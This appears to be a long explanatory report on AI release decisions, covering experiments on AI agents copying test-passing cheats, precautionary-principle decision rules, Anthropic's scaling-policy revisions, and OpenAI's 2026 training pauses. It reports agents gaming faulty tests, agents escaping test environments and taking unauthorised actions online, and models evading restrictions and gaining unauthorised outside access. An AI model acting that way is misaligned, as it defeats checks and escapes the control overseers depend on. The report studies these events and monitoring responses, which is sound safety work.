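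Catching cheats gave limited protection against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated, nearly all of them after seeing it labelled as rejected. Even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to pass the test, and no correct solution can pass it.

Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came before the record labelled a cheat as accepted. After a teammate posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82% when it was already labelled as accepted. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests. An audit note reversing the acceptance reduced copying, but only from 96% to 68%.

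Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, with one planted cheater in each network and no acceptance labels. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the share stayed at 12% after three rounds. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so a cheat doesn't spread in every task.

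Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. So the results show that contact with other agents can greatly change a frozen model's behaviour, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

The results also suggest an easy control, which is to start a new conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, even though the record for the new problem was empty, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate after an accepted cheat was 39%. Starting fresh therefore removed most of the effect, much as rollback would for a self-learning system, although agents also lose useful context.

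Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record might work too, but Vaid has not tested it. A developer that tried this would need to keep a copy where the agents couldn't read it, so investigators could still find out what happened.

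## The precautionary argument for holding back

Tests, safety cases and outside reviews usually leave some doubt about whether a system's controls are adequate. According to the precautionary argument, that doubt can itself be a reason to hold the system back. The strength of that reason depends on how bad it would be to release a system with inadequate controls or to hold back one with adequate controls, and on whether anyone would learn something by waiting.

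### Weak and strong forms

The precautionary principle emerged in West Germany in the 1970s in response to problems such as acid rain and pollution of the North Sea. It now has more than 20 definitions. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) compares three that differ in strictness.

The best-known weak form of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992. Under the declaration, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

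This rules out one excuse for doing nothing. A regulator who applied it to AI could require a filter on a chatbot before anyone had proved that chatbots help people make weapons, but would still need grounds for thinking the threat serious and the filter worth its cost. The declaration doesn't specify who has to prove what.

The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity that threatens health or the environment. The Wingspread Statement, which 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists signed in 1998, takes this form. It doesn't mention costs or require the threat to be serious or irreversible. Applied to AI, it would require a developer to show that its controls are adequate, rather than requiring critics to show that they aren't. Who has the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin. In Anthropic's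 "zone of ambiguity", nobody could show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so whoever had the burden would fail to meet it.

The Wingspread Statement does not specify how much proof is enough. In 2002, the president of Friends of the Earth told a US Senate committee that risky activities should wait until "scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Kaivanto calls this the super-strong form and notes that, read literally, it requires complete certainty, a higher standard than that of a criminal court. Testing could not provide that certainty for any AI system, because the upper bound on the failure rate stays above zero however many trials the system passes.

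### A rule for release

A workable standard has to accept some chance of error. Let p be the probability that the controls are inadequate, R the cost of wrongful release, and W the cost of wrongful restraint. Releasing the system has an expected cost of p × R, and holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W. Release is the better choice when

p × R < (1 − p) × W, which is the same as p < W/(W + R).

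If wrongful release would be 99 times as bad as wrongful restraint, the limit is 1%. If it would be nine times as bad, the limit is 10%, and if the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%. A developer with the burden of proof then has the definite task of bringing p below the limit.

Kaivanto reaches an equivalent rule through signal detection theory, a method for deciding when a noisy measurement should count as a signal. This approach also shows how good the evidence has to be. Suppose the limit is 1% and a reviewer initially puts p, the chance that the controls are inadequate, at 10%. Adequate controls would pass a test 95% of the time, and inadequate ones 20% of the time. If the controls pass, p falls to 2.3%, so she should still hold the system back. If inadequate controls would pass only 5% of the time, p falls to 0.6% and she should release it.

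The worse the test is at telling the two cases apart, the less its result matters. If the test is useless, the decision depends entirely on what the reviewer believed beforehand and how she weighs the two errors. Kaivanto expects people who distrust the science to be in roughly this position. Some of them will want no restrictions on AI, others will want to shut down its development, and neither group will change its mind because of a study.

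The extreme positions treat one kind of error as infinitely bad. If R is infinite, the limit is zero and nobody may release anything, while an infinite W raises the limit to 100%, so nobody may hold anything back. Some advocates of the "innovation principle", which European industry representatives have promoted since 2013, come close to this second position by arguing that speculative harms should not delay concrete benefits. Kaivanto thinks the moderate versions of the two principles are compatible, because both require regulators to consider the harm from each kind of error.

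Agreeing on R and W is the hard part, since a developer will tend to use its own losses. Suppose that R is 99 times W for society, and that the developer would bear all of W, as lost revenue, but only a tenth of R. Society's limit would be 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, while the developer's would be 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%. The developer could apply the rule honestly and still release a system with a 5% chance of inadequate controls, which should be held back under society's limit.

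Other people have reasons to inflate R. An established company might exaggerate the danger of a new competitor's model. Gollier and Treich (2020) warn in *Precautionary principle* that people can misuse the principle for protectionism. The rule makes people state their assumptions, but it doesn't settle these disputes.

### The value of waiting

The rule compares releasing a system with holding it back permanently. A decision-maker can often wait instead, and sometimes that is better than either option.

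Suppose a system would bring a benefit of 1 in each of two periods. There is a 1% chance that releasing it, in either period, would cause irreversible harm of 150. Wrongful restraint would cost 2, the lost benefit. Wrongful release would cost 148, which is the harm minus the benefit. The limit is therefore 2/150, or 1.3%, and since the chance of harm is only 1%, the rule favours release. But the full set of choices looks like this:

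| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never release | 0 |
| Release now | 2 − 0.01 × 150 = 0.5 |
| Wait one period, learn the truth, and release only if safe | 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 |
| Wait one period, learn nothing, and release anyway | 1 − 0.01 × 150 = −0.5 |

Waiting is worth almost twice as much as releasing now if the decision-maker learns the truth in the meantime. If they learn nothing, releasing now is best, because waiting gives up a period's benefit and leaves them facing the same risk.

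Most investigations fall in between. Suppose a period of study never raises a false alarm but detects a dangerous system with probability q. Waiting is then worth 0.99 − 1.49 × (1 − q), which is more than 0.5 only if q is above about 67%. A developer or critic who asks for more time should therefore be able to say how they will use it and how likely it is to expose a problem if one exists.

The example also depends on the harm being irreversible. If users would notice the problem during the first period, and the developer could then withdraw the system after harm of only 10, releasing now would be worth 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × (1 − 10), or 1.89, which is far better than waiting. The case for waiting is stronger for a company that publishes a model's parameters, because it can't recall the copies, than for one that runs the model on its own computers and can withdraw it.

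Economists have studied this problem since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a society should allow development that destroys a wilderness. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates their argument with a forest that could become farmland. Preserving the forest for two periods is worth 320 if it turns out to contain something valuable, such as useful genetic information, and 60 if it doesn't. Preserving it for one period and then farming it is worth 140.

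If the two outcomes are equally likely, committing now to permanent preservation is worth 190. Waiting is worth 230, because the owner can keep the forest if it proves valuable and farm it if it doesn't. Farming at once is therefore justified only if it is worth more than 230, although an ordinary comparison with permanent preservation would have set the threshold at 190. Economists call the gain from keeping the choice open quasi-option value.

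The OECD also cautions that waiting can do damage, as it does with climate change, where warming continues while governments wait for better science. It adds that quasi-option value may be small in practice. A study of forests in Costa Rica found that it justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than estimating the ordinary benefits of the forest correctly. The same could be true of AI, where people disagree widely about the benefits and harms themselves.

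### When expected learning favours caution

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found that expecting to learn more about a danger is not always a reason to be more careful in the meantime. They modelled a product whose harm depends on its total use over two periods. Between the periods, people learn more from research about how harmful it is.

Better research has two opposing effects on how much people should use at first. It lets them adjust later, which makes the future look better and gives them less reason to hold back now. But it also makes their later use vary more, because that use depends on what the research finds, and cautious people prepare for this by using less now.

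Which effect is stronger depends on people's attitude to risk. Let v(x) be the value people get from consuming an amount x. Their risk aversion is A = −v″/v′, and their "prudence", which measures how strongly they save in response to risk, is P = −v‴/v″. For risks that are small or have only two possible outcomes, the prospect of better research favours caution when P is greater than 2A. In a standard family of preferences, A = γ/x and P = (γ + 1)/x, so the condition holds only when γ is less than 1. Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100.

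In a numerical example with γ = 0.5, people start with even odds on whether the product is very harmful. If they expect a study that will shift the odds to 70:30 one way or the other, the best level of early use falls from 10 units to 4. It falls below 2 if they also can't undo the early exposure. With γ = 2 and exposure they can undo, expecting the study increases the best level of early use.

Uncertainty doesn't automatically justify caution, even when research is under way. Irreversibility is the better argument for caution, because in this model its own effect always favours keeping options open. An AI developer who wants to justify a delay should identify what people couldn't undo.

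### How people find out about harm

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to the spread of AI through an economy. In their main example, society initially puts the chance that the new technology will lead to a disaster at 20%. If there is going to be a disaster, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology at that point can't switch back, and they suffer damage worth one to five times what they produce.

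Each year without a disaster makes society a little more confident, so the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. It is best to let the least dangerous sectors adopt the technology first and the others later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

Surprisingly, a more productive technology should spread more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with the technology's abilities, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes a short delay matter less relative to later benefits. By their formula, the first sectors would adopt the faster-growing technology after about nine years, compared with 18 for the slower one, but the most dangerous sectors would have to wait longer.

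These timescales depend on the model's assumptions, especially about the speed of learning. If a disaster would arrive after two years on average instead of 20, the same formula gives full adoption in about 12 years for the slower-growing technology, because a few years without a disaster would then be much stronger evidence of safety. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread.

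Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harm by using the technology, and that more use makes discovery more likely. Suppose the technology brings a benefit of 1 per period, but also does damage of 5 per period if it is harmful, and people value the next period at 90% of this one. Without learning, they should use the technology only if the chance that it is harmful is below 20%.

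If a period of full use would reveal whether the technology is harmful, and people could then stop, the limit rises to 32%. At a 30% chance of harm, for example, they expect to lose 0.5 in the first period. But there is a 70% chance that they find the technology harmless and keep using it. That chance is worth 0.63 today, so they expect to gain overall.

If they couldn't stop, the best choice may be to start small. At a 20% chance of harm, both full use and no use are worth zero in this example, while use at half scale is worth 0.18. It gives people an even chance of discovering a harmful technology while they depend on it only half as much. Gans's general results for the first period are:

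| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, and pessimists may adopt a little |
| By studying it without use | No change | Optimists slow down, and pessimists don't change |

The two papers reach different conclusions, but both favour caution when people can't reverse adoption and the expected benefits exceed the expected harm. They disagree about whether AI's harms show up without use, and the answer probably depends on the harm. A laboratory can test whether a model explains how to grow a virus, but it can't easily test what happens to education once most pupils have a chatbot, which is the kind of harm Gans has in mind.

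### Risks on both sides

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's best-known objection to the strong form is that it forbids every option, because both acting and not acting carry risks. For example, suppose 60 of the hospital's 400 sepsis patients a year get treatment late without the sepsis alert, compared with eight with it. Three more months of testing would then mean 13 more late treatments and, if one in four of those patients dies, about three more deaths. A rule against anything that threatens health would forbid both using the alert and delaying it.

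This is a strong objection to any version that considers only the risks of new things. It is much weaker against the release rule, which includes the losses from wrongful restraint. A restriction can also create a new danger, as happened when countries phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to protect the ozone layer. Some replacements contributed to global warming, and some were toxic to laboratory animals. Kaivanto counts such side effects among the losses from restriction. They raise W and reduce the harm that restraint would prevent, so the limit on p rises.

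The philosopher Daniel Steel defends precaution by requiring that it be proportionate. A precaution must not create a danger that the principle, applied equally strictly, would also forbid. Among the precautions that pass this test, people should prefer those with the smallest downsides. A ban on the sepsis alert would fail if the evidence that delay kills patients was as good as the evidence that the alert does. Requiring nurses to keep up their rounds would pass. If every option fails, the decision-maker has to go back to comparing their downsides.

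Proportionality also favours restricting only the dangerous uses of a technology rather than all of them. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can improve on an unregulated market by letting low-damage sectors adopt the technology freely and making the others wait until a set date. The regulator must know roughly which sectors are dangerous. This approach works less well for a general-purpose model, because a customer who buys access for drafting contracts can use the same model to attack computers.

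### Harms that appear only in use

Howell (2024) argues in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* that nobody can prevent harms they can't foresee. She thinks ordinary risk management probably suits older AI built on explicit symbols, but not generative AI, whose makers and users don't know in advance what it will do, so she considers some harm inevitable while society learns. She prefers rules for particular uses, along with insurance and ways to compensate people who are harmed.

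In the interview *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), Howell asked how anyone could learn the technology's risks without releasing it. She gave the example of an early rule that required a man with a flag to walk in front of a motor car. Lawmakers were thinking of runaway horses, although an engine was easier to control than a horse. Pedestrians got used to watching for the man, so they were unprepared for fast cars when he was no longer required.

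Howell is right that some evidence comes only from use, but the first release need not be a full one. In the two-period example, suppose that studying the system teaches nothing, but that a trial with a tenth of the users would reveal the truth, with a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the irreversible harm. The trial is worth 0.99 × 1.1 + 0.01 × (0.1 − 15), or 0.94, which is much better than the 0.5 from releasing to everyone and nearly as good as learning the truth without any use.

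A small trial can also miss harms. By the 3/n bound, a trial with 1,000 users and no serious harm can't rule out a harm that affects one user in 400. Effects on a whole labour market or school system may not appear until most people use the technology. Like a period of study, the trial in the example would have to catch at least about two-thirds of dangerous systems to be better than a full release.

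Some regulators run limited trials of this kind, called regulatory sandboxes, which usually last about six months. According to Kaivanto, they work because they cap the damage from a wrongful release while the regulator learns how likely harm is and how severe it would be. He doubts that they suit general-purpose models, because nobody can list all the uses and estimate the harm from each. Capping the number of users would still limit many ordinary harms, but it would protect less against a rare catastrophe, which a single user might cause.

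Compensation is also limited, because it suits harms that are small enough to pay for and easy to trace, such as a faulty credit decision. No insurer could cover a pandemic, and a developer that knows it would go bankrupt before paying in full has little reason to worry about the damages it couldn't pay. Howell also pointed out that researchers had counted only 123 incidents of harm from AI in 2023, very few compared with the number of uses. But counts that rely on voluntary reports are weak evidence that harm is rare.

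### Unreliable probabilities

The release rule needs a value for p, but for the worst outcomes there is no record to estimate it from. *AI Snake Oil*, a newsletter written by computer scientists, has argued that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are too unreliable to justify restrictions. Its argument starts from the principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

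In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, published on the legal website Lawfare, Tokson (2024) replies that this principle would invalidate much of existing law. Governments have long acted on rough estimates of risks such as pandemics and climate change. He also thinks estimates of AI risk have some basis. In a survey he cites, most AI experts put the chance of human extinction or something comparable at 10% or more. People can also break such a scenario into steps, estimate the probability of each by comparing it with past events, and multiply the results. For the step in which a more capable species displaces a weaker one, Tokson points to the extinctions humans have caused.

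Multiplying guessed probabilities doesn't make them more reliable. If a scenario has three steps, each with a plausible probability of 20% to 60%, the product could be anywhere from 0.8% to 21.6%. Humans' treatment of other species may also not be a good guide to AI.

But a decision doesn't always need a precise figure. Suppose that reviewers can say only that p is between 0.1% and 10%:

| Cost of wrongful release | Limit on p | Decision |
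|---|---|---|
| 4 times W | 20% | Release |
| 99 times W | 1% | Depends on p |
| 9,999 times W | 0.01% | Hold back |

The uncertainty about p matters only in the middle row, where the limit falls inside the range and more evidence could change the decision. Waiting or running a limited trial is most likely to be worthwhile there. In the other two rows, arguing about the exact probability is a waste of time, although people may still disagree about which row they are in.

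Tokson proposes a "maximin" strategy as another way to decide without good probabilities. The decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the two-period example, the worst outcome of release is a net loss of 148 and the worst outcome of never releasing is zero, so maximin would forbid release even if the chance of harm were one in a trillion. Tokson avoids this result by applying maximin only where the risk of catastrophe is more than trivial. That is sensible, but it still requires someone to judge roughly how probable catastrophe is.

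The appeal to freedom deserves more weight than Tokson gives it. A restriction that rests on contested estimates burdens people who reasonably disagree, and that burden should be counted in W. It is also a reason to prefer restrictions that expire unless the government justifies them again. But unreliable probabilities are a problem for both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, a developer can't claim to have shown that it is low. People outside the company also bear the consequences of a release they didn't choose.

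### How precaution differs by kind of system

Delay is most useful for a fixed rule-based system, because a short delay can settle many questions about it. The reviewer who listed the 32 combinations for the rule-based sepsis alert could find all nine conflicts in an afternoon. A week's delay for this review would lead to about one late treatment and might prevent many more. After that, she would learn little from further reading, and resolving the remaining doubts would require patient records and a trial on the wards.

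Information is also useless if it wouldn't change the decision. The Australian government went ahead with Robodebt despite its lawyers' warning, so another six months of study would have helped only if someone had been willing to act on the findings.

Evidence about a frozen learned model builds up more slowly, but it continues to apply because the model doesn't change. In the hospital's tests, increasing the number of patients from 200 to 2,000 narrowed the interval for the miss rate from about seven percentage points to about two. Halving that interval would take about 8,000 patients. At some point, the harm from treatments delayed by further testing outweighs the benefit of a more precise estimate, and the hospital should either release the alert or reject it.

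The time gained by holding back a general-purpose model may be wasted if developers spend it on more of the same tests. If the model recognises most of them as tests, running them for another three months will hardly raise the chance of detecting a problem. The delay is easier to justify if developers use it to build more realistic tests or run a laboratory trial.

No delay before release can settle the main doubt about a self-learning system, because the versions that need checking don't exist yet. Developers can use the delay to improve the starting model and the tests for updates, but precaution has to continue after release for as long as the system keeps learning.

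One part of this is limiting what the system can do, whatever it learns, as a barrier does for a robot arm. Another is making changes reversible. If a quick return to an earlier version would reduce R, the harm from wrongful release, from 99W to 19W, the limit on p rises from 1% to 5%. A hospital with a tested rollback procedure can accept more doubt about each update than one without. Rollback can't help patients who have already died, so it lowers R only to the extent that staff notice the fault early.

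Permission to use the system should also expire. Suppose the chance that controls are inadequate must not exceed 1%, that it is 0.2% at release, and that each monthly update has a 0.4% chance of making adequate controls inadequate without anyone noticing. The total chance is just under 1% after two updates and about 1.4% after three. The hospital should therefore retest the system after every second update, and renew permission only if the test is strong enough to bring the chance back down. Permission for a frozen model may also need to expire if its behaviour changes through memory or contact with other agents.

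Renewal keeps the burden of proof on the hospital or the manufacturer, as under the strong form of the principle, but the proof has to cover only a short period instead of all future versions. Renewal also requires deciding what happens if the proof is late. Switching the alert off would return the hospital to 60 late treatments a year. Keeping the last approved version would usually be safer, at least until the patients or the laboratory's methods have changed so much that it no longer fits the ward.

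## How restraint has worked in practice

Developers and regulators have used several options between full release and prohibition. They have added controls without being sure the controls were needed, promised to stop under stated conditions, paused for days or weeks, released models to a small group of users first, and limited models to their own staff. Most of these examples are recent, and much of the evidence comes from two companies.

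### Controls before proof

In May 2025, Anthropic switched on a stricter set of risk controls called ASL-3, short for "AI Safety Level 3". These mainly protect against people with modest resources and expertise who want a model's help with chemical or biological weapons. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, lists filters, limits on access and security measures among the controls. Anthropic had not established that its models needed these controls, but in this "zone of ambiguity" it chose to act as if the threshold for them had been crossed.

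This was easier to justify than withholding the model would have been, because the controls were much less of a burden. Suppose a dangerous model would do 200 units of harm, and either the controls or withholding the model would prevent all of it. If the controls impose a burden of 1 unit, they are worthwhile when the chance that the model is dangerous is above 0.5%. If withholding the model imposes a burden of 50 units, the chance must be above 25%. A reviewer who put the chance at 5% should therefore support releasing the model with the controls.

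Anthropic says it could introduce ASL-3 at a reasonable cost to the company, and that some other developers now run similar filters for biological weapons. But a filter also hinders users when it blocks harmless questions, such as a student's question about how a virus enters a cell. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its model Claude Fable 5 by roughly 85%.

Such a large cut is possible because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose that ten in a million biology requests are dangerous, and that a filter catches nine of them but also blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. It would block about 5,000 requests, nearly all of them harmless. Cutting that number by 85% would leave about 750, which could still include the same nine dangerous requests.

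Testers would have to run the old and new versions of the real filter on the same dangerous requests to find out whether the new one still catches as many. If it does, at least 85 of every 100 earlier blocks protected nobody. Developers may also find it easier to notice when a filter blocks too much than when it blocks too little, since blocked users complain and nobody can count the attacks that a filter deterred.

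### A promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate controls in place before its models reached the next capability threshold. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies.

The promise had an escape clause from the start. Williams and Freund trace it to a footnote that at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its controls if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Many people still thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

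Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic gave several reasons, including that its thresholds had proved unclear, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the controls later thresholds would require were beyond any single company. For example, RAND considers its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".

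The main reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Whether a pause reduces the risk of catastrophe depends partly on how much more reckless it makes rivals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful developer adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and each of two rivals adds 1.5, for a total of about 3.5%. If the careful developer pauses and the rivals carry on as before, the total falls to 3%. If the rivals become more reckless and each adds 1.6 points, the total is 3.2% and the pause still helps. But if each adds 1.8 points, the total rises to 3.6% and the pause makes things worse.

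Some argue that a careful company shouldn't pause because less careful rivals would continue. This is hard to refute, since nobody has measured how much one company's pause changes its rivals' behaviour. It is also convenient for a company that wants to continue, since any developer can claim to be the careful one. The argument could still be right, and Williams and Freund accept that the competition problem is real.

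They also report a less familiar argument for the change. Crossing a threshold could have triggered very expensive controls or a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. The policy could then have made the company less honest in its risk assessments.

The timing invites suspicion. The old policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that crossing it was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, for doubling the speed of AI progress. It also removed a commitment to make a positive case, once a model crossed the lower threshold, that the risks were acceptable. Anthropic did keep some of the substance of that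 commitment by publishing a report on Opus 4.6's risks without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold.

### What replaced the promise

Anthropic kept its existing controls and turned the more demanding ones into recommendations for the whole industry. It added regular risk reports, a public list of nonbinding safety goals, and a commitment to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective controls if the cost is comparable. If it goes ahead with a model partly because the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models, the risk report must be approved by its board and by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints directors to the board.

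Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. A company that had promised to pause would have faced public scrutiny, and possibly regulators, if it released a model without adequate controls. A pause would also have been a credible signal of danger. They doubt that a report admitting unacceptable risk while defending a release would cause the same alarm. They worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without offering more transparency in return. They also argue that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

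They became more positive because they thought Anthropic was unlikely to keep the promise. Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, or used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred that Anthropic drop the promise and explain why. They also valued the risk reports for covering models that only Anthropic's staff can use.

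Under its old policy, Anthropic started with strong controls and could weaken them if competitors didn't match them. Under the new one, it starts with weaker controls and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. If every company followed the old policy, all of them would keep strong controls until one weakened its own, whereas under the new policy each could wait indefinitely for another to strengthen its controls first.

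Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. Version 3.1, in April, stated that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May and was still the latest on 1 July, mainly revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. None of the three restored the promise to pause.

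### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused twice in 2026, after AI agents it was testing got out of their test environments and took unauthorised actions on the internet.

In its first pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. The pause began in late July and lasted two weeks, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). OpenAI announced it on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

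The second reason OpenAI gave for slowing down was an unreleased model called Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had a "Critical" level of hacking ability, so it paused any internal Astra work that didn't meet its new security requirements. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the "Critical" threshold.

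Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy had committed it to pausing development at that threshold. This commitment may explain why OpenAI limited work with Astra. It is a weaker explanation for the training pause, which, if Kahn's dates are right, began before OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra.

The second pause followed another incident on 20 September. OpenAI said it would resume training only after confirming that the gap in its controls was closed and doing more adversarial testing. It also expected to have to pause again as AI develops (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Training resumed on 1 October, six days after the announcement.

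### Who decided that training could resume

Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives the company's reasons for resuming but doesn't say who made the decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of senior staff recommends controls, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. If OpenAI followed that procedure, its own leaders made the decision to resume. The company had told the White House in August that it would delay Astra, but a White House official described this as voluntary, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

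The stated grounds were that OpenAI had tightened security, barred internet access, and set teams of AI agents to try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. These steps roughly match the conditions the company had set. But only tests run after the last fix are evidence about the repaired system.

In a pilot review earlier in the year, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several other vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its controls on live systems, but they had not been able to verify this when they published their findings three weeks after training resumed.

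*OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, raises a more general objection about an earlier case. OpenAI had withdrawn a model from internal use after it evaded its restrictions, then restored limited access some weeks later with new monitoring. The company said that in a replay of earlier incidents, the monitoring caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones, but it did not state a required detection rate. The monitoring was also deliberately switched off for the security tests that led to the July incident, so it gave no protection there despite its success elsewhere.

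The post calls OpenAI's condition for resuming circular, because development stops until the company has specified controls that meet a standard it has never published. That is slightly too strong, since OpenAI could have a demanding internal standard. But outsiders can't tell whether it does, or whether the company lowered the standard when the delay became expensive. The post mentions a proposal by Alaga and Schuett to set a higher bar for resuming than for stopping. For example, a developer might stop after one serious escape and resume only after 1,000 varied attempts without one.

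OpenAI has moved towards this in principle. On 28 September, three days before training resumed, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an aspiration.

### What the pauses bought

As the previous section's example showed, a delay does little good unless someone uses it to learn or fix something. OpenAI used the first pause to isolate its test environments more strictly and to extend automated monitoring to more of its training. Staff are expected to stop an activity if the monitoring raises its most serious alert and they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, though only for one activity at a time.

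The new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as what it monitors, and OpenAI says the security work brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Some of the delayed work was probably safety research, which the company said it would move to the new environments first.

The improvements weren't sufficient, since another agent got out about a month after OpenAI announced them. Kahn draws the same conclusion. The second pause at least exposed flaws the company hadn't known about, but too little time has passed since then to conclude that no others remain.

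The pauses also bear on Anthropic's argument about competition. By November, Google's researchers were testing a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which was the strongest model in their study. So a leading developer can stop for a couple of weeks without falling far behind. Stopping for a year while rivals continue would be a much harder test, and no leading developer has tried it.

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's example and pause in August. It said that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By then it knew of three of the four cases in which its own models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

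### Releasing in stages

Utah is trying a gradual release of a medical AI system. In a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026, software from the company Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The software can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

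In the first stage, the doctor can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient, but in the second, the doctor can only discover it later. If the doctor finds nothing wrong in the first 100 cases, the zero-failure bound puts the failure rate below about 3%. After 500 clean cases, the bound falls to about 0.6%. One failure in those 500 would raise it to just under 1%, so the decision to loosen oversight ought to depend on what the doctor finds as well as how many patients the software has treated.

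Whether 0.6% is low enough depends on the drug. Among 10,000 patients, it would mean up to 60 bad prescriptions. If most of those caused a rash, people might reasonably accept them in exchange for quicker treatment. They shouldn't accept the same rate for a blood thinner, where a wrong dose can kill. Restricting prescriptions to a short list of skin treatments therefore protects patients at least as much as the doctor's reviews do.

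A review that finds no problems also doesn't prove the prescription was correct. Some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy, and if the software never asked about pregnancy, a doctor reading its record might not notice the omission. Reactions that take weeks to appear could be missing from the record.

The weekly sample is a much weaker check than the earlier stages. Suppose the service grows to 1,000 patients a week and the doctor reviews 20 of them. At a failure rate of 0.6%, about six patients a week get a bad prescription, but the sample has only an 11% chance of including at least one of them. On average, it would take the doctor about nine weeks to see the first. That could be acceptable for a stable system, but a software update would be a good reason to return to the earlier stages.

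Axios reports that AI companies also release some models to selected partners first. When a model is good at hacking, this can give defenders time to repair their systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may help defenders more than attackers. Restraint that delays defenders' access could waste that period.

But trusted partners are a poor sample of future users. A company that picks 500 reliable organisations and sees no misuse has learned almost nothing about what criminals will do, because it chose the partners for being unlikely to misuse the model. So this kind of early access is better for finding accidents and fixing vulnerabilities than for testing controls against misuse.

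### Keeping a model inside the company

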